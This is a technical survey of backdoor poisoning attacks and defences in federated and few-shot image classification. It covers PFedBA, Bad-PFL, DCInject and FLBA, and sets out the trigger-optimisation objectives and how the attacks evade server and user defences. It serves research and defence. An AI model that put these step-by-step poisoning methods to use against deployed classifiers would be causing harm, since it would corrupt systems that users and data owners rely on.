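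## 2022 to 2025: keeping the classifier local as a defence

In a 2022 paper, Chen, Babakniya and colleagues planted a backdoor in a shared meta-learner and found that adapting the model to clean examples mostly failed to remove it. They also proposed a defence that each user can apply alone. The user mixes the shared weights with random ones, discards the shared classifier head, and classifies images by their similarity to the local support set. This brought the attack success rate down to chance on Omniglot and mini-ImageNet, but greatly reduced the model's accuracy on mini-ImageNet. Researchers in personalised federated learning tested a simpler version, in which users share only part of a model. It stopped some basic attacks, but attackers later designed triggers that get past it.

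### A similarity classifier with partly random weights

A server that takes the median of the users' updates can stop the same attack, but it has to read each update. Chen and colleagues wanted a defence that would work when users encrypt their updates, so they changed the adaptation step on each user's device. The changed step has four stages.

1. The user downloads the shared weights θ and draws random weights θᵣ, of the kind used to start an untrained network. The user then mixes them, with δ between 0 and 1:

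θ′ = δθ + (1 − δ)θᵣ

2. The user keeps the feature extractor f with these mixed weights and discards the head.
3. For an image x and a support image xₖ with label yₖ, the user computes a similarity score, turns the scores into attention weights, and takes a weighted vote:

s(x, xₖ) = β · cos(α ⊙ f(x), f(xₖ))

a(x, xₖ) = exp s(x, xₖ) / Σⱼ exp s(x, xⱼ)

ŷ = Σₖ a(x, xₖ) yₖ

4. The user trains α and β on the support set for a few steps, then trains them together with θ′.

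Here α is a vector of gates, one number between 0 and 1 for each feature, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors element by element. The factor β controls how strongly the vote favours the most similar images. Without the gates, the factor β and the training on the support set, this would be an ordinary matching network.

Chen and colleagues argue that the attacker cannot poison α and β, which never leave the user's device, and that the attention rule can learn to ignore features unrelated to the support images. But the rule is unlikely to learn to ignore a feature that responds only to the trigger. Such a feature is close to zero on clean images, so training on them does almost nothing to close its gate.

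The table compares the results at δ = 0.3 with those from ordinary adaptation of the same poisoned model for 500 steps. All figures are approximate percentages. The ASR for ordinary adaptation is for held-out triggered images.

| Dataset | ASR, ordinary / defended | ASR with the backdoor class in the support set, ordinary / defended | Accuracy on unseen classes, ordinary / defended |
|---|---|---|---|
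| Omniglot | above 80 / 20 | 10 / 0 | above 99 / above 96 |
| mini-ImageNet | 50 / 20 | 30 / 10 | 50 / 35 |
| CelebA | 92 / 50 | 82 / 45 | 74 / 70 |

The best evidence for the defence comes from Omniglot, where the attack success rate fell to the 20% expected by chance in a 5-way task and accuracy dropped by only about three points. On CelebA, the attack success rate was still 30 points above chance.

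The mini-ImageNet result is less convincing because the classifier's accuracy on unseen classes had fallen from about 60% before the attack to 35%. That is not far above the 26.6% that Vinyals and colleagues got by comparing raw pixels. Such an inaccurate classifier may also fail to recognise the trigger, so an ASR of 20% does not show that the defence removed the backdoor selectively.

The researchers used new classes only to measure accuracy. They measured the attack success rate, as in the attack experiments, on tasks made of new groups of five meta-training classes.

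### What the random weights contribute

The outcome depended strongly on δ, the share of the mixture given to the trained weights. At δ = 0.3, the random weights count 2.3 times as much as the trained ones, and at δ = 0.6 they count 0.67 times as much. At 0.6, the backdoor survived on Omniglot, and the ASR on CelebA was about 90%. On mini-ImageNet, 0.6 still removed the backdoor, but accuracy was no better than at 0.3.

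Too much randomness also reduces accuracy. On Omniglot, lowering δ from 0.4 to 0.2 reduced it by about three points. A user who does not know the trigger cannot measure the ASR, so they have no direct way to choose δ. Chen and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

On CelebA at 0.6, the ASR was still about 90% even though the defended users had discarded the shared head. Most of the backdoor on CelebA must therefore be in the feature extractor rather than in a shortcut in the head. The same is probably true for Omniglot, but the mini-ImageNet results don't show where the backdoor is.

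In another experiment, Chen and colleagues kept the random weights at δ = 0.3 but used an ordinary head and ordinary gradient steps instead of the similarity classifier.

- **Omniglot:** the results were almost the same as with the full defence.
- **mini-ImageNet:** the ASR was 30%, compared with 20% for the full defence. With the backdoor class in the support set, it was 20% compared with 10%.
- **CelebA:** the ASR was 20% to 30%, lower than the full defence's 45%, but accuracy fell from above 70% to about 60%.

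The random weights therefore seem to account for most of the defence's effect. The similarity classifier lowered the ASR by a further ten points on mini-ImageNet. On CelebA, it preserved accuracy but also preserved more of the backdoor. The experiments did not include a similarity classifier with unmixed weights (δ = 1), but the results at δ = 0.6 suggest it would fail on Omniglot and CelebA.

Chen and colleagues also tried to recover the lost accuracy by having users run 100 or 1,000 extra episodes on their own data before adapting, but this did not help. In one mini-ImageNet test, the version with an ordinary head fell to 20% accuracy at the start of adaptation, and its ASR was high afterwards. The similarity classifier was more stable.

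The researchers report that their defence lowered accuracy by about 20 points in total on mini-ImageNet and 10 on CelebA, whereas the server's median lowered it very little. The local defence makes sense mainly when nobody is allowed to inspect the updates.

### Sharing only part of a model

In personalised federated learning, users train a shared model and each adapts it to their own data. Some systems use MAML's objective for this, while others use plain fine-tuning or a penalty that keeps each personal model close to the shared one. Unlike in federated meta-learning, all users have the same list of classes, and each output always stands for the same class. The main studies of backdoors in these systems therefore test adaptation to new data from the same classes, not to new classes.

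Qin, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning*, investigated whether personalisation protects users from backdoors. They tested six personalisation methods against four kinds of trigger on CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes) and FEMNIST (handwritten characters, with each user's data from one writer). One malicious user, who could alter their own data but not the training procedure, took part in every tenth round.

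The four methods that share the whole model gave little protection. Even 50 epochs of fine-tuning on a user's clean data left the attack success rate (ASR) unchanged. One of them, pFedMe, seemed more robust at first, but its ASR rose by 15 points when users trained for six local epochs per round instead of three.

The other two methods share only part of the model. In FedRep, users share the feature extractor and each keeps a private head. In FedBN, users keep their batch-normalisation layers private, which rescale features throughout the network. FedRep held the ASR below 20% for the strongest trigger, a faint cartoon cat blended over the whole image, and below 10% for the others. FedBN kept the ASR below 20% for all four triggers on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the larger of two networks. But when every user's data had the same mix of classes, FedBN no longer protected this network, probably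 because the users' private layers became too similar.

Under FedRep, the shared layers still learned the trigger. When Qin and colleagues plotted the extractor's features, most triggered images formed a single cluster, but the private heads had never learned to connect that cluster with the target class.

Fan, Hu and colleagues (2025) confirmed this directly in *Bad-PFL*. They attacked FedRep in two ways, with attack success rates (ASRs) of 28.4% and 20.3%. They then froze the poisoned shared layers and trained the private heads for 15 steps on a mixture of clean and triggered images, which raised the ASRs to 98.7% and 96.0%. The same training on top of clean shared layers gave only about 11%, so the heads could not have learned the backdoor that quickly by themselves. A private head is therefore a weak protection if an attacker can also tamper with the examples used to train it, which in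 a few-shot system are the support set.

### Resetting the head

Qin and colleagues based a defence called Simple-Tuning on FedRep's advantage. It works on a model that users have already trained. Each user resets the head to random weights and retrains it on local data for ten epochs, leaving the other layers unchanged. The table gives the percentage ASR on CIFAR-10 for models trained with ordinary federated averaging. The patch is a BadNets-style square of 3 by 3 pixels.

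| Network and trigger | Original model | Head retrained without a reset | Head reset and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, patch | 89.2 | 90.1 | 39.3 |
| ResNet-18, blended image | 97.5 | 97.4 | 47.2 |
| Small network, patch | 76.5 | 71.0 | 6.4 |
| Small network, blended image | 76.7 | 77.1 | 13.8 |

Simple-Tuning did not reduce clean accuracy in these tests. On ResNet-18 it raised it from 78% to 81%.

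Retraining without a reset fails for a reason that follows from the gradient. For an image with feature values fⱼ, the gradient of the usual classification loss for the weight between feature j and class k is

(pₖ − yₖ) fⱼ

where pₖ is the predicted probability of class k, and yₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. If feature j responds only to the trigger, fⱼ is close to zero on clean images and the weight hardly changes. A reset erases the weight, and clean training does not rebuild it.

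With ten classes, chance is about 10%, so a reset left a substantial backdoor in ResNet-18. The extractor may give triggered images some of the target class's features. A head trained only on clean images would then assign many of them to the target, as in the latent backdoor.

In few-shot learning, a prototypical network builds a new head from the support set for every task, so it already has the benefit of resetting the head. It should also have the same limitation, because a backdoor that copies the target's features does not depend on the old head.

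### Conflicting results on private layers

Later studies on CIFAR-10 found that private layers gave much less protection. Lyu and colleagues, Fan and colleagues, and *DCInject* (Birhan, Wesego and colleagues, 2026) each gave the attacker ten of 100 users, so about 10% of the updates were malicious, compared with 1% in the experiments of Qin and colleagues. For each study, the table compares the strongest fixed-trigger attack with the new attack the study introduced. Values are ASRs in per cent, and a dash means the study has no such result.

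| Study | Fixed trigger, FedBN | Fixed trigger, FedRep | New attack, FedBN | New attack, FedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | below 20 | below 20 | – | – |
| Lyu and colleagues | 52.7 | 59.8 | 98.7 | 99.4 |
| Fan and colleagues | 59.5 | 28.4 | 82.2 | 98.0 |
| Birhan and colleagues | 94.9 | – | 96.8 | – |

The larger share of malicious updates probably explains part of the difference from 2023, but the later studies' results also differ from each other. Fan et al. and Birhan et al. used the same type of network and similar training settings, yet their FedBN results for fixed triggers differ by 35 points. They used different triggers and trained their attacks differently, which may matter more than the choice of private layers.

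The FedBN results from Lyu and colleagues need some caution because, in five of the seven CIFAR-10 rows, both the accuracy and the ASR match full sharing with fine-tuning to one decimal place. Their FedRep results are more informative about partial sharing.

*BapFL*-style attacks on partial sharing appeared in the same year as the optimistic results on local classifiers. *You Can Backdoor Personalized Federated Learning* (2023) combines two simple poisoning strategies to attack systems with private layers, and reports that the attack remained a serious threat even against the best of six defences.

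### PFedBA: a trigger that clean training reinforces

PFedBA, the attack of Lyu and colleagues, matches the backdoor's gradient to that of the clean task, and a short calculation shows why this helps the backdoor to survive adaptation. Write g for the gradient of the clean loss, b for the gradient of the backdoor loss, and η for the step size. When a victim takes one small step on clean data, the backdoor loss changes by approximately

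−η (b · g)

If the two gradients are unrelated, b · g is near zero and the backdoor stays about as strong as before. Clean training weakens the backdoor if the gradients point in opposite directions and strengthens it if they point the same way. The attacker can only estimate g from the malicious users' data, so the method depends on other users' gradients being similar to theirs.

Lyu and colleagues also tested PFedBA against defences on the server and on the users' devices. The table gives PFedBA's ASR in per cent, with first-order MAML before the slash and Hessian-free MAML after it.

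| Defence | Applied by | Fashion-MNIST | N-BaIoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.3 / 93.0 | 93.7 / 82.7 |
| Multi-Krum | Server | 99.1 / 90.7 | 93.8 / 78.4 |
| Trimmed mean | Server | 98.6 / 89.1 | 89.2 / 74.1 |
| DnC | Server | 99.0 / 89.3 | 93.6 / 82.2 |
| FLAME | Server | 99.4 / 73.8 | 96.4 / 79.3 |
| Neural Cleanse | User | 79.1 / 70.6 | 76.8 / 71.8 |
| Neural attention distillation | User | 88.1 / 76.7 | 81.6 / 73.2 |

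The server defences target unusual updates. Multi-Krum averages only updates that lie close to others, and trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values for each weight. DnC discards updates that stand out along the main direction of variation. FLAME groups similar models, limits the size of their weights and adds noise. These methods have little to detect here because the optimised trigger requires only small changes to the model.

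The two user defences, Neural Cleanse and neural attention distillation, reduced the ASR more consistently, but never below 70%. Neural Cleanse reconstructs the trigger and, here, also trains the model to ignore it. Neural attention distillation retrains the model on clean data, using a fine-tuned copy as a guide. Against simple repeated poisoning with a fixed trigger, they left ASRs between 11% and 46%. *BDPFL* (2025) proposes a distillation defence for personalised federated learning.

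Hessian-free MAML had a lower ASR than first-order MAML in every row. It also had lower clean accuracy (for example, 87.5% compared with 92.1% on Fashion-MNIST under PFedBA), so its greater resistance may come partly from learning less well.

PFedBA needs both gradient alignment and a starting trigger that already tends to make the clean model predict the target class. On Fashion-MNIST with Hessian-free MAML, removing the starting trigger cut the attack success rate from about 90% to below 11% under the Multi-Krum and DnC defences. With FedRep, removing gradient alignment cut it from above 87% to below 27% under DnC and FLAME.

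The attack also defeated FedRep's private heads, with an ASR of at least 93% on all four datasets without a server defence. This is likely because the trigger produces features that a clean head already associates with the target. The trigger is large, though. On Fashion-MNIST it is a 10-by-10-pixel square in the centre that covers about 13% of the image, so a person looking at the input would probably notice it.

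### Bad-PFL: natural features as a trigger

Fan and colleagues went further and dropped the fixed pattern. Their attack, Bad-PFL, gives each image its own faint trigger, made of features that a model learns from clean pictures of the target class. Every user who trains on such pictures then helps to maintain the backdoor. For an image x with true class y, the triggered image is

x + δ(x) + ξ(x)

The first addition, δ(x), comes from a generator network G that the attacker trains to push images towards the target class:

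δ(x) = ε · G(x)

The second makes the true class harder to recognise. It is one step of an ordinary evasion attack on the shared model F, with loss L:

ξ(x) = σ · sign(∇ₓ L(F(x), y))

Both ε and σ are 4/255, so no pixel changes by more than about 3% of the brightness range. Whenever the server selects a malicious user, that user updates the generator to fit the current shared model, then trains the model to respond to the generated triggers.

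On CIFAR-10, the attack using both target features and disruptive noise had an ASR of 98.0% against FedRep and 82.2% against FedBN. Without the target features, the ASR fell to 12.8% and 13.7%. Without the noise, it fell only to 79.3% and 68.6%, so most of the attack's success depends on the target features.

Further training on clean data hardly affected Bad-PFL. After 45 extra steps, its attack success rate (ASR) was 97.0% with FedRep and 80.1% with FedBN. Neurotoxin, an earlier attack designed for persistence, fell from 59.5% to 18.4% with FedBN over the same number of steps. Taking the median of the updates reduced Bad-PFL's ASR to 77.2% with FedRep and 50.5% with FedBN, but it also lowered clean accuracy by six to ten points. A defence that used only the signs of the updates brought the ASR below 25%, but clean accuracy was only 31% to 34%.

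Bad-PFL resembles an evasion attack as well as a backdoor. Its trigger uses features that clean models also rely on, so it would probably sometimes fool an unpoisoned model. Measuring how much the poisoning adds would require applying the same procedure to an unpoisoned model, but the main comparison on CIFAR-10 doesn't include that baseline.

Fan and colleagues criticise PFedBA for using a fixed pattern that defenders can detect, and say that common defences easily counter such attacks. Lyu and colleagues' results contradict the second claim for the six defences they tested, and Fan and colleagues did not include PFedBA in their own comparison of attacks.

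Neither attack has an obvious way to target classes the attacker does not know. PFedBA optimises its trigger for a specified output, and Bad-PFL's generator learns the features of a specified class. If the attacker had pictures of a future target class, Bad-PFL's approach might work against a few-shot learner, since a useful feature extractor has to represent that class's natural features. Bad-PFL would also be a harder test of Chen and colleagues' defence, because they tried their random weights and similarity classifier only against fixed triggers.

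### Triggers in the frequency domain

Birhan and colleagues' attack, DCInject, spreads the trigger over the whole image in a different way. It converts the image into spatial frequencies, reduces the component that represents average brightness, adds random noise at selected frequencies, and converts the result back. They argue that users' private layers are less likely to suppress a change in the image's overall statistics than to suppress a small patch.

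The results with FedBN give only weak support to this argument. On CIFAR-10, DCInject's ASR was 96.8% (standard deviation 2.4 points), but a plain BadNets patch reached 94.9% (standard deviation 3.7 points). On CIFAR-100, Bad-PFL did slightly better than DCInject, with 98.2% compared with 96.8%.

The difference was much clearer after I-BAU, a defence that searches for changes to the input that mislead the model and trains the model to resist them. After 20 rounds on a ResNet-10, the patch's ASR had fallen from 98.1% to 9.5%, while the two versions of DCInject still had ASRs of 88.8% and 66.4%. On a VGG-16, the ASRs after the defence were 58.6% for the patch and 75.1% and 90.3% for the two versions of DCInject, so which version resisted the defence better depended on the network.

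## 2023 to 2024: backdoors planted through the support set

Users who download a clean model from an official source still have to find a few pictures of each new class. Kato and colleagues formulated a backdoor attack on this step in a technical report, *Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Meta-Learned Few-Shot Classifiers* (2022), and in a 2023 journal article. They describe earlier support-set poisoning as an attack on the classifier's availability, and a backdoor as an attack on its integrity. In their experiments, the attack was effective against MAML.

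Poisoning the support set avoids most of the obstacles that episodes create for an attacker. The class numbers are already fixed, and the target class is certain to be in the task, so the attack success rate (ASR) needs no scaling by 5/C. The backdoor also doesn't have to survive adaptation, because adaptation creates it. But the attacker has very few images to work with and gains control of only one adapted classifier. When the victim next adapts to a task with clean images, it starts again from the clean model.

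Liu and colleagues tested seven existing backdoor attacks under these conditions and found most of them weak. They then designed the Few-shot Learning Backdoor Attack (FLBA), which hides the poison in faint changes to correctly labelled images.

### Seven existing attacks on a small support set

Liu and colleagues attacked Baseline++, MAML and a prototypical network, each with a 12-layer feature extractor trained on clean data. They poisoned only the support sets of 5-way 5-shot mini-ImageNet tasks. They averaged the results over 600 random test episodes and repeated the whole test five times.

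Four of the existing attacks are dirty-label. BadNets pastes a patch onto the image, Blended mixes in a second picture, Refool adds what looks like a reflection in glass, and WaNet slightly warps the image. Label-Consistent, a clean-label attack, makes pictures of the target class harder to learn from and adds a trigger, so that the model relies on the trigger instead. TUAP, also clean-label, was designed for video and uses a trigger optimised against the model. The seventh attack, from *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), keeps the trigger out of the training pictures.

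The table gives the ASR before the slash and benign accuracy after it, both in per cent.

| Attack | Labels | Baseline++ | MAML | Prototypical network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 19.2 / 71.4 | 18.1 / 65.2 | 17.3 / 69.9 |
| BadNets | Dirty | 36.2 / 64.4 | 50.4 / 53.6 | 20.6 / 49.9 |
| Blended | Dirty | 52.3 / 62.9 | 65.6 / 54.3 | 21.1 / 50.5 |
| Refool | Dirty | 69.8 / 65.3 | 50.4 / 54.1 | 17.1 / 51.1 |
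| WaNet | Dirty | 59.7 / 46.2 | 44.0 / 54.0 | 20.7 / 26.3 |
| Label-Consistent | Clean | 14.5 / 55.1 | 26.4 / 62.3 | – |
| TUAP | Clean | 34.8 / 64.9 | 77.1 / 58.6 | – |
| Hidden trigger | Clean | 26.8 / 59.3 | 21.7 / 56.5 | – |
| FLBA | Clean | 89.1 / 65.5 | 81.2 / 63.6 | 60.1 / 61.6 |

The unattacked models have an ASR of 17% to 19%, so the ASR must include triggered images that truly belong to the target class. BadNets therefore had no effect on the prototypical network, where its ASR was 20.6%. If a fifth of the triggered images belong to the target class, FLBA redirected at least 86% of the other images on Baseline++, 76% on MAML and 50% on the prototypical network. These minimums assume that the classifier got every target-class image right, and the true figures are higher if it got some wrong.

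Liu and colleagues conclude that the older attacks cannot combine a high ASR with good accuracy. Their results support this clearly for prototypical networks, but less clearly for MAML and Baseline++. On MAML, TUAP reached an ASR of 77.1%, only four points below FLBA, though its accuracy was five points lower. On Baseline++, Refool had almost the same accuracy as FLBA and an ASR of 69.8%. Its main weakness there is that the victim can see the wrong labels.

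Liu and colleagues report no results for the three clean-label attacks on prototypical networks because, they explain, these attacks use the output of a trained classifier, which such networks lack. But prototypical networks do produce class scores, and Xu and colleagues had already computed gradients through those scores to poison a support set. It should therefore be possible to adapt the clean-label attacks, so FLBA's advantage on prototypical networks is only over dirty-label attacks.

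### Why small support sets resist ordinary triggers

Unlike BadNets poisoning of an ordinary network, few-shot adaptation cannot train the early layers to detect a trigger. Baseline++ keeps its feature extractor frozen and MAML hardly changes its own, so the classification head can use a trigger only if the extractor already responds to it.

A clean extractor is unlikely to respond strongly to a small patch. Liu and colleagues plotted the features of clean images and of the same images with four dirty-label triggers. The triggered images lay close to the clean ones, with BadNets images the closest, though a two-dimensional plot shows these distances only roughly. With so few examples, the head cannot learn to separate two groups that overlap. If the attacker poisons only a few images, the head fits the clean ones and the trigger has no effect. Poisoning many makes the head fit the trigger,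 but it then classifies images less accurately.

Dirty labels do further damage in a prototypical network. Suppose the attacker adds a trigger to one picture from each of the other four classes and labels all four as the target. The target class now has five genuine pictures and four mislabelled ones. Even if the trigger has no effect on the features, the mislabelled pictures move the prototype four ninths of the way towards the average of the other classes. This probably explains why three of the dirty-label attacks lowered the prototypical network's accuracy by about 20 points without any gain for the attacker.

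The poison is also easy to see. In one support set that Liu and colleagues show, the dirty-label attacks put pictures of wolves among the bowls. Clean-label attacks with a visible trigger keep the labels correct, but the same odd pattern appears on several bowls. A victim who notices the pattern can discard those pictures or watch for it in later queries.

### How FLBA hides the trigger

To solve both problems, an FLBA attacker needs a trigger that the clean extractor already responds to strongly, and support images that do not contain the trigger. Here f is the feature extractor, T(x) is image x with the trigger patch pasted in, and D is the cosine distance between two feature vectors (1 minus their cosine similarity). The patch measures 16 by 16 pixels on an 84-by-84 image, or 3.6% of its area.

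1. The attacker searches for the patch that moves features as far as possible from where they were, by maximising the sum of

D(f(x), f(T(x)))

over a set of images. These can be the support images or any others. The target class plays no part in this step.

2. The attacker makes a faint change δ to each support image of the target class, so that its features move towards those of the triggered version:

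minimise D(f(x + δ), f(T(x))) + λ₁ D(f(x + δ), f(x))

3. The attacker changes each support image of the other classes so that its features move away from the trigger:

maximise D(f(x + δ), f(T(x))) − λ₂ D(f(x + δ), f(x))

4. The victim adapts the model to the altered pictures. Later, the attacker adds the visible patch to a query image.

No pixel changes by more than 8/255, the same limit as in MetaAttacker's mini-ImageNet tests, and all labels stay correct. The terms with λ₁ and λ₂ keep each picture's features near their original position, which protects benign accuracy.

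Let u be the features of a clean image and v those of its triggered version, both scaled to length one. If we ignore the limit on pixel changes, the formula for the target class is smallest when the new features point in the direction v + λ₁u, and the formula for the other classes is largest when they point in the direction λ₂u − v. If u and v are at right angles and both λ values are 1.5, the target-class features turn 34 degrees towards the trigger, and the others turn 34 degrees away from it. A smaller λ allows a larger turn.

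The victim sees 25 ordinary pictures with correct labels. In feature space, however, a shift towards the trigger reliably indicates the target class, and the head learns to use it. A query image with the real patch has a much larger shift than any support image.

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* also hides the trigger only during training, arguing that when the backdoor is activated, whether it works matters more than whether anyone can see the trigger. According to Liu and colleagues, this older method fails in few-shot learning because its trigger pattern is fixed in advance and because it needs many images from the other classes. FLBA instead optimises the trigger and alters every support image.

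### A worked example with two prototypes

The following simplified, hypothetical example shows how far a trigger has to move features before a prototypical network misclassifies an input.

Suppose the target class has mean features a, and another class has mean features a + d. The trigger shifts the features of every image by the same vector t, which is at right angles to d. If a fraction r of the target's support images carry the trigger, the target's prototype moves to a + rt, and the other class's prototype stays at a + d.

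A typical image of the other class with the trigger has features a + d + t. Its squared distance from its own prototype is |t|². Its squared distance from the target's prototype is

|d + (1 − r)t|² = |d|² + (1 − r)²|t|²

The two terms separate because d and t are at right angles. The network assigns the image to the target when the second distance is smaller than the first:

|t|²(1 − (1 − r)²) > |d|²

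If one picture in five is poisoned (r = 0.2), the expression in brackets is 0.36, so the shift must be at least 1.67 times as long as the gap. If all five are poisoned, the shift only has to be longer than the gap. A patch that barely moves the features fails in both cases, which matches the result for BadNets.

Moving the prototype also affects clean images. A typical clean image of the target has features a, at distance r|t| from its own prototype and |d| from the other, so the network misclassifies it once r|t| exceeds |d|. The attacker therefore needs a shift between two limits, listed in the table as multiples of the gap.

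| Share of target images with the trigger | Shift needed for the attack | Shift at which clean target images fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 5.00 |
| 0.4 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| 0.6 | 1.09 | 1.67 |
| 0.8 | 1.02 | 1.25 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

More poison makes the attack easier but narrows the range in which it goes unnoticed. If all five pictures carry the full trigger, that range disappears, and the attack succeeds only by ruining the model's accuracy on the target class.

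Moving the features of all five pictures a fifth of the way shifts the prototype exactly as much as putting the full trigger on one picture. FLBA's attractive changes work in this way, and λ₁ sets how far they go. The changes to the other classes help further. If they move the other prototype backwards by st, the condition becomes

|t|²((1 + s)² − (1 − r)²) > |d|²

With r and s both at 0.2, the shift needs to be only 1.12 times the gap, instead of 1.67. The upper limit also disappears when r and s are equal, because a typical clean image then always stays closer to its own prototype. In real classes, however, images spread out around the mean, the trigger does not shift every image equally, and the target prototype has to be closer to the triggered image than those of four other classes.

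### Results across learners

FLBA did worst on the prototypical network, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the lack of training on the support set. Training may matter because a prototypical network, written as a linear classifier, gives each feature a weight proportional to its value in the prototype, so a small shift towards the trigger adds only a small weight. A trained head can keep increasing that weight as long as doing so reduces its error on the support images. FLBA may also do worse because it optimises cosine distance, whereas a standard prototypical network compares squared Euclidean distances, which also depend on the length of the vectors.

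*BAPFL* later found a similar resistance in federated systems that exchange prototypes, and attributed it partly to how these systems learn from the prototypes. Its attack, which poisons the prototypes, overcame this resistance.

Liu and colleagues also attacked six more recent learners on mini-ImageNet. SKD and Negcos are fine-tuning methods like Baseline++, R2D2 and LEO are meta-learners, and DN4 and RENet compare features without training on the support set. All figures are percentages.

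| Learner | Accuracy without attack | ASR under FLBA | Accuracy under FLBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKD | 66.4 | 60.4 | 60.2 |
| Negcos | 78.7 | 82.0 | 67.4 |
| R2D2 | 73.7 | 87.3 | 61.1 |
| LEO | 69.3 | 79.3 | 53.9 |
| DN4 | 75.2 | 60.6 | 62.3 |
| RENet | 69.1 | 68.2 | 66.7 |

Learners that compare features again have lower success rates than most of the others, between 60% and 68% including the prototypical network. SKD is the exception among those that train on the support set. The table shows little sign that episodic training decides the outcome, since Baseline++ and Negcos fall into the same range as MAML, R2D2 and LEO. How a learner uses its support set seems to matter more.

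Liu and colleagues describe accuracy under attack as good, but it fell by 11 to 15 points on Negcos, R2D2, LEO and DN4, a larger loss than the main results suggest. A victim might still not notice, because someone who adapts a model once to a new set of classes may not know what accuracy to expect.

On tieredImageNet, a larger ImageNet subset with 608 classes, FLBA was even more successful. The results are probably for Baseline++, the learner used in most of the additional tests. Liu and colleagues report the following percentages.

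| Attack | Benign accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1 | 19.5 |
| FLBA | 66.3 | 99.2 |
| Refool | 64.8 | 75.6 |
| WaNet | 48.7 | 71.2 |
| Blended | 56.6 | 65.0 |
| BadNets | 56.9 | 55.9 |
| TUAP | 64.7 | 21.2 |
| Label-Consistent | 42.7 | 15.8 |

All four dirty-label attacks also did better here than on Baseline++ with mini-ImageNet. An extractor trained on 351 classes instead of 64 may pick up more kinds of visual detail, including triggers. If so, better feature extractors would make support-set backdoors easier to plant, but Liu and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the number of training classes.

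### Shots, poisoned images and trigger size

FLBA's success rate reached 77.1% even in 1-shot tasks, where the attacker has only five pictures to alter. An attack such as BadNets has to poison the only picture of some class, so the victim cannot learn both that class and the trigger. FLBA's success rate rose with the number of shots and levelled off after about 15. The attacker altered the whole support set at every size, so the share of poisoned images stayed the same and the improvement must come from giving the head more examples to learn from.

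Poisoning only some of the classes was less effective. These results are for Baseline++.

| Images altered | ASR (%) | Benign accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Target class only (5 of 25) | 54.0 | 67.1 |
| Other four classes only (20 of 25) | 73.8 | 69.4 |
| All classes | 89.1 | 65.5 |

The other four classes contribute more in total, but they also contain four times as many pictures. An attacker can plant a backdoor without changing the target class's pictures, because moving the other classes' features away from the trigger leaves the target as the nearest match for a triggered image. In the prototype example, too, pushing the other class back by a fifth of the shift helps slightly more than pulling the target forward by the same amount.

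The success rate also rose steadily as the attacker altered more images within a class, and accuracy hardly changed. The changes are too faint to see, so an attacker who can alter every image has little reason to alter fewer.

Trigger size had a large effect on FLBA. Its ASR was 36.6% with a patch of 6 by 6 pixels, half a per cent of the image, and 99.1% with a patch of 26 by 26 pixels, almost a tenth of the image. BadNets improved only from 33.3% to 37.8% over the same range, so a larger patch helps little unless the attacker also optimises it for the extractor. FLBA is hidden from the person who collects the support set, but the patch is visible in the query image, and at the larger sizes anyone who checks the inputs would see it.

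The λ settings that raise attack success also lower accuracy, as the formulas suggest. With λ₂ at 1.5, lowering λ₁ from 2.5 to 1.0 raised the ASR from 84.8% to 94.4% and reduced accuracy from 65.6% to 63.1%. The main Baseline++ result of 89.1% matches the one for λ₁ = 2. The paper gives 1.5 as the initial setting for both values, which produced an ASR of 92.7% and an accuracy of 64.2%.

### Fine-tuning, Neural Cleanse and other defences

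A victim might try to remove the backdoor by training further on clean images. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned classifier for ten epochs on the clean originals of the support images, and the ASR stayed above 80%. When they instead used new support images from another dataset, the ASR dropped sharply in the first epoch but was still 77.5% after ten.

Qin and colleagues found the same weakness when users retrained a head without resetting it. However, the test makes defence look harder than it is, because the extractor is clean and the backdoor exists only in what the model learned from the support set. A victim who has trusted pictures can discard the adapted classifier and build a new one from the original model. For a prototypical network, this requires computing five new means. Defence is harder for a victim who has no trusted pictures, and fine-tuning on clean data does not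 help that person either.

Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct a trigger, flags a model whose anomaly index exceeds 2. The index was 0.67 for FLBA, 1.04 for WaNet, 2.25 for Refool, 3.04 for Blended and 4.64 for BadNets (4.06 in Liu and colleagues' text). It therefore flagged BadNets, which worked on about a third of the images, but missed the most successful attack. This may be because Neural Cleanse looks for an outlier among the classes, and a 5-way classifier has only five.

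Changing the brightness, contrast, saturation or hue of the images had almost no effect on the ASR. Even at the strongest setting, it fell at most from 92.7% to 91.6%.

These defences all come from ordinary classification. Liu and colleagues did not try the detector that Tan and colleagues had designed for support sets, which filters out fine detail and measures how much the class scores change. It looks well suited to FLBA, because the attacker makes faint pixel changes to every image of a class, and the detector worked best under those conditions. But the terms with λ₁ and λ₂ limit how far the features move, which could weaken the detector's signal. The attacker could also optimise the changes to survive the filter.

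*Adapting Few-Shot Classification via In-Process Defense* (2024) protects few-shot learners against a backdoor in the pre-trained model. It derives a representation of the task from the support set and uses it to guide feature extraction, so the trigger no longer matches the features it was meant to activate. The method withstood backdoor attacks in tests on Meta-Dataset. Because it relies on the support set, it may not help when the attacker has poisoned that set.

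### How much the attacker has to know and control

FLBA's results depend on two strong assumptions. The attacker knows the victim's feature extractor and type of learner, and alters all the support images.

A victim who accepts pictures from an untrusted source may well need them only for a class that is hard to find, such as a rare disease, and already have pictures of the common classes. If the rare disease is the target class, the relevant result is 54.0% rather than 89.1%. If it isn't, the attacker controls only one non-target class, which the experiments do not test. The full attack applies to a victim who downloads a complete small dataset from a stranger.

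It also fits another use that Liu and colleagues mention. The owner of a set of images could poison them before publishing them, then test whether someone else's classifier responds to the trigger. A response would suggest that the classifier's maker had used the images without permission. The second assumption holds because the owner controls every image, but the owner would still have to guess the extractor.

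FLBA fails if the attacker guesses the wrong feature extractor. Liu and colleagues prepared poison on one of three extractors, a small four-layer network and two deeper ones, and tested it on the others. The average attack success rate (ASR) was about 20%, which is chance. Combining the changes from several extractors raised it above 40%. Oldewage and colleagues had seen a similar drop in effectiveness with poison that uses no trigger. FLBA can fail in more ways, because both the patch and the hidden changes have to move features in the intended direction on a network the attacker has never seen.

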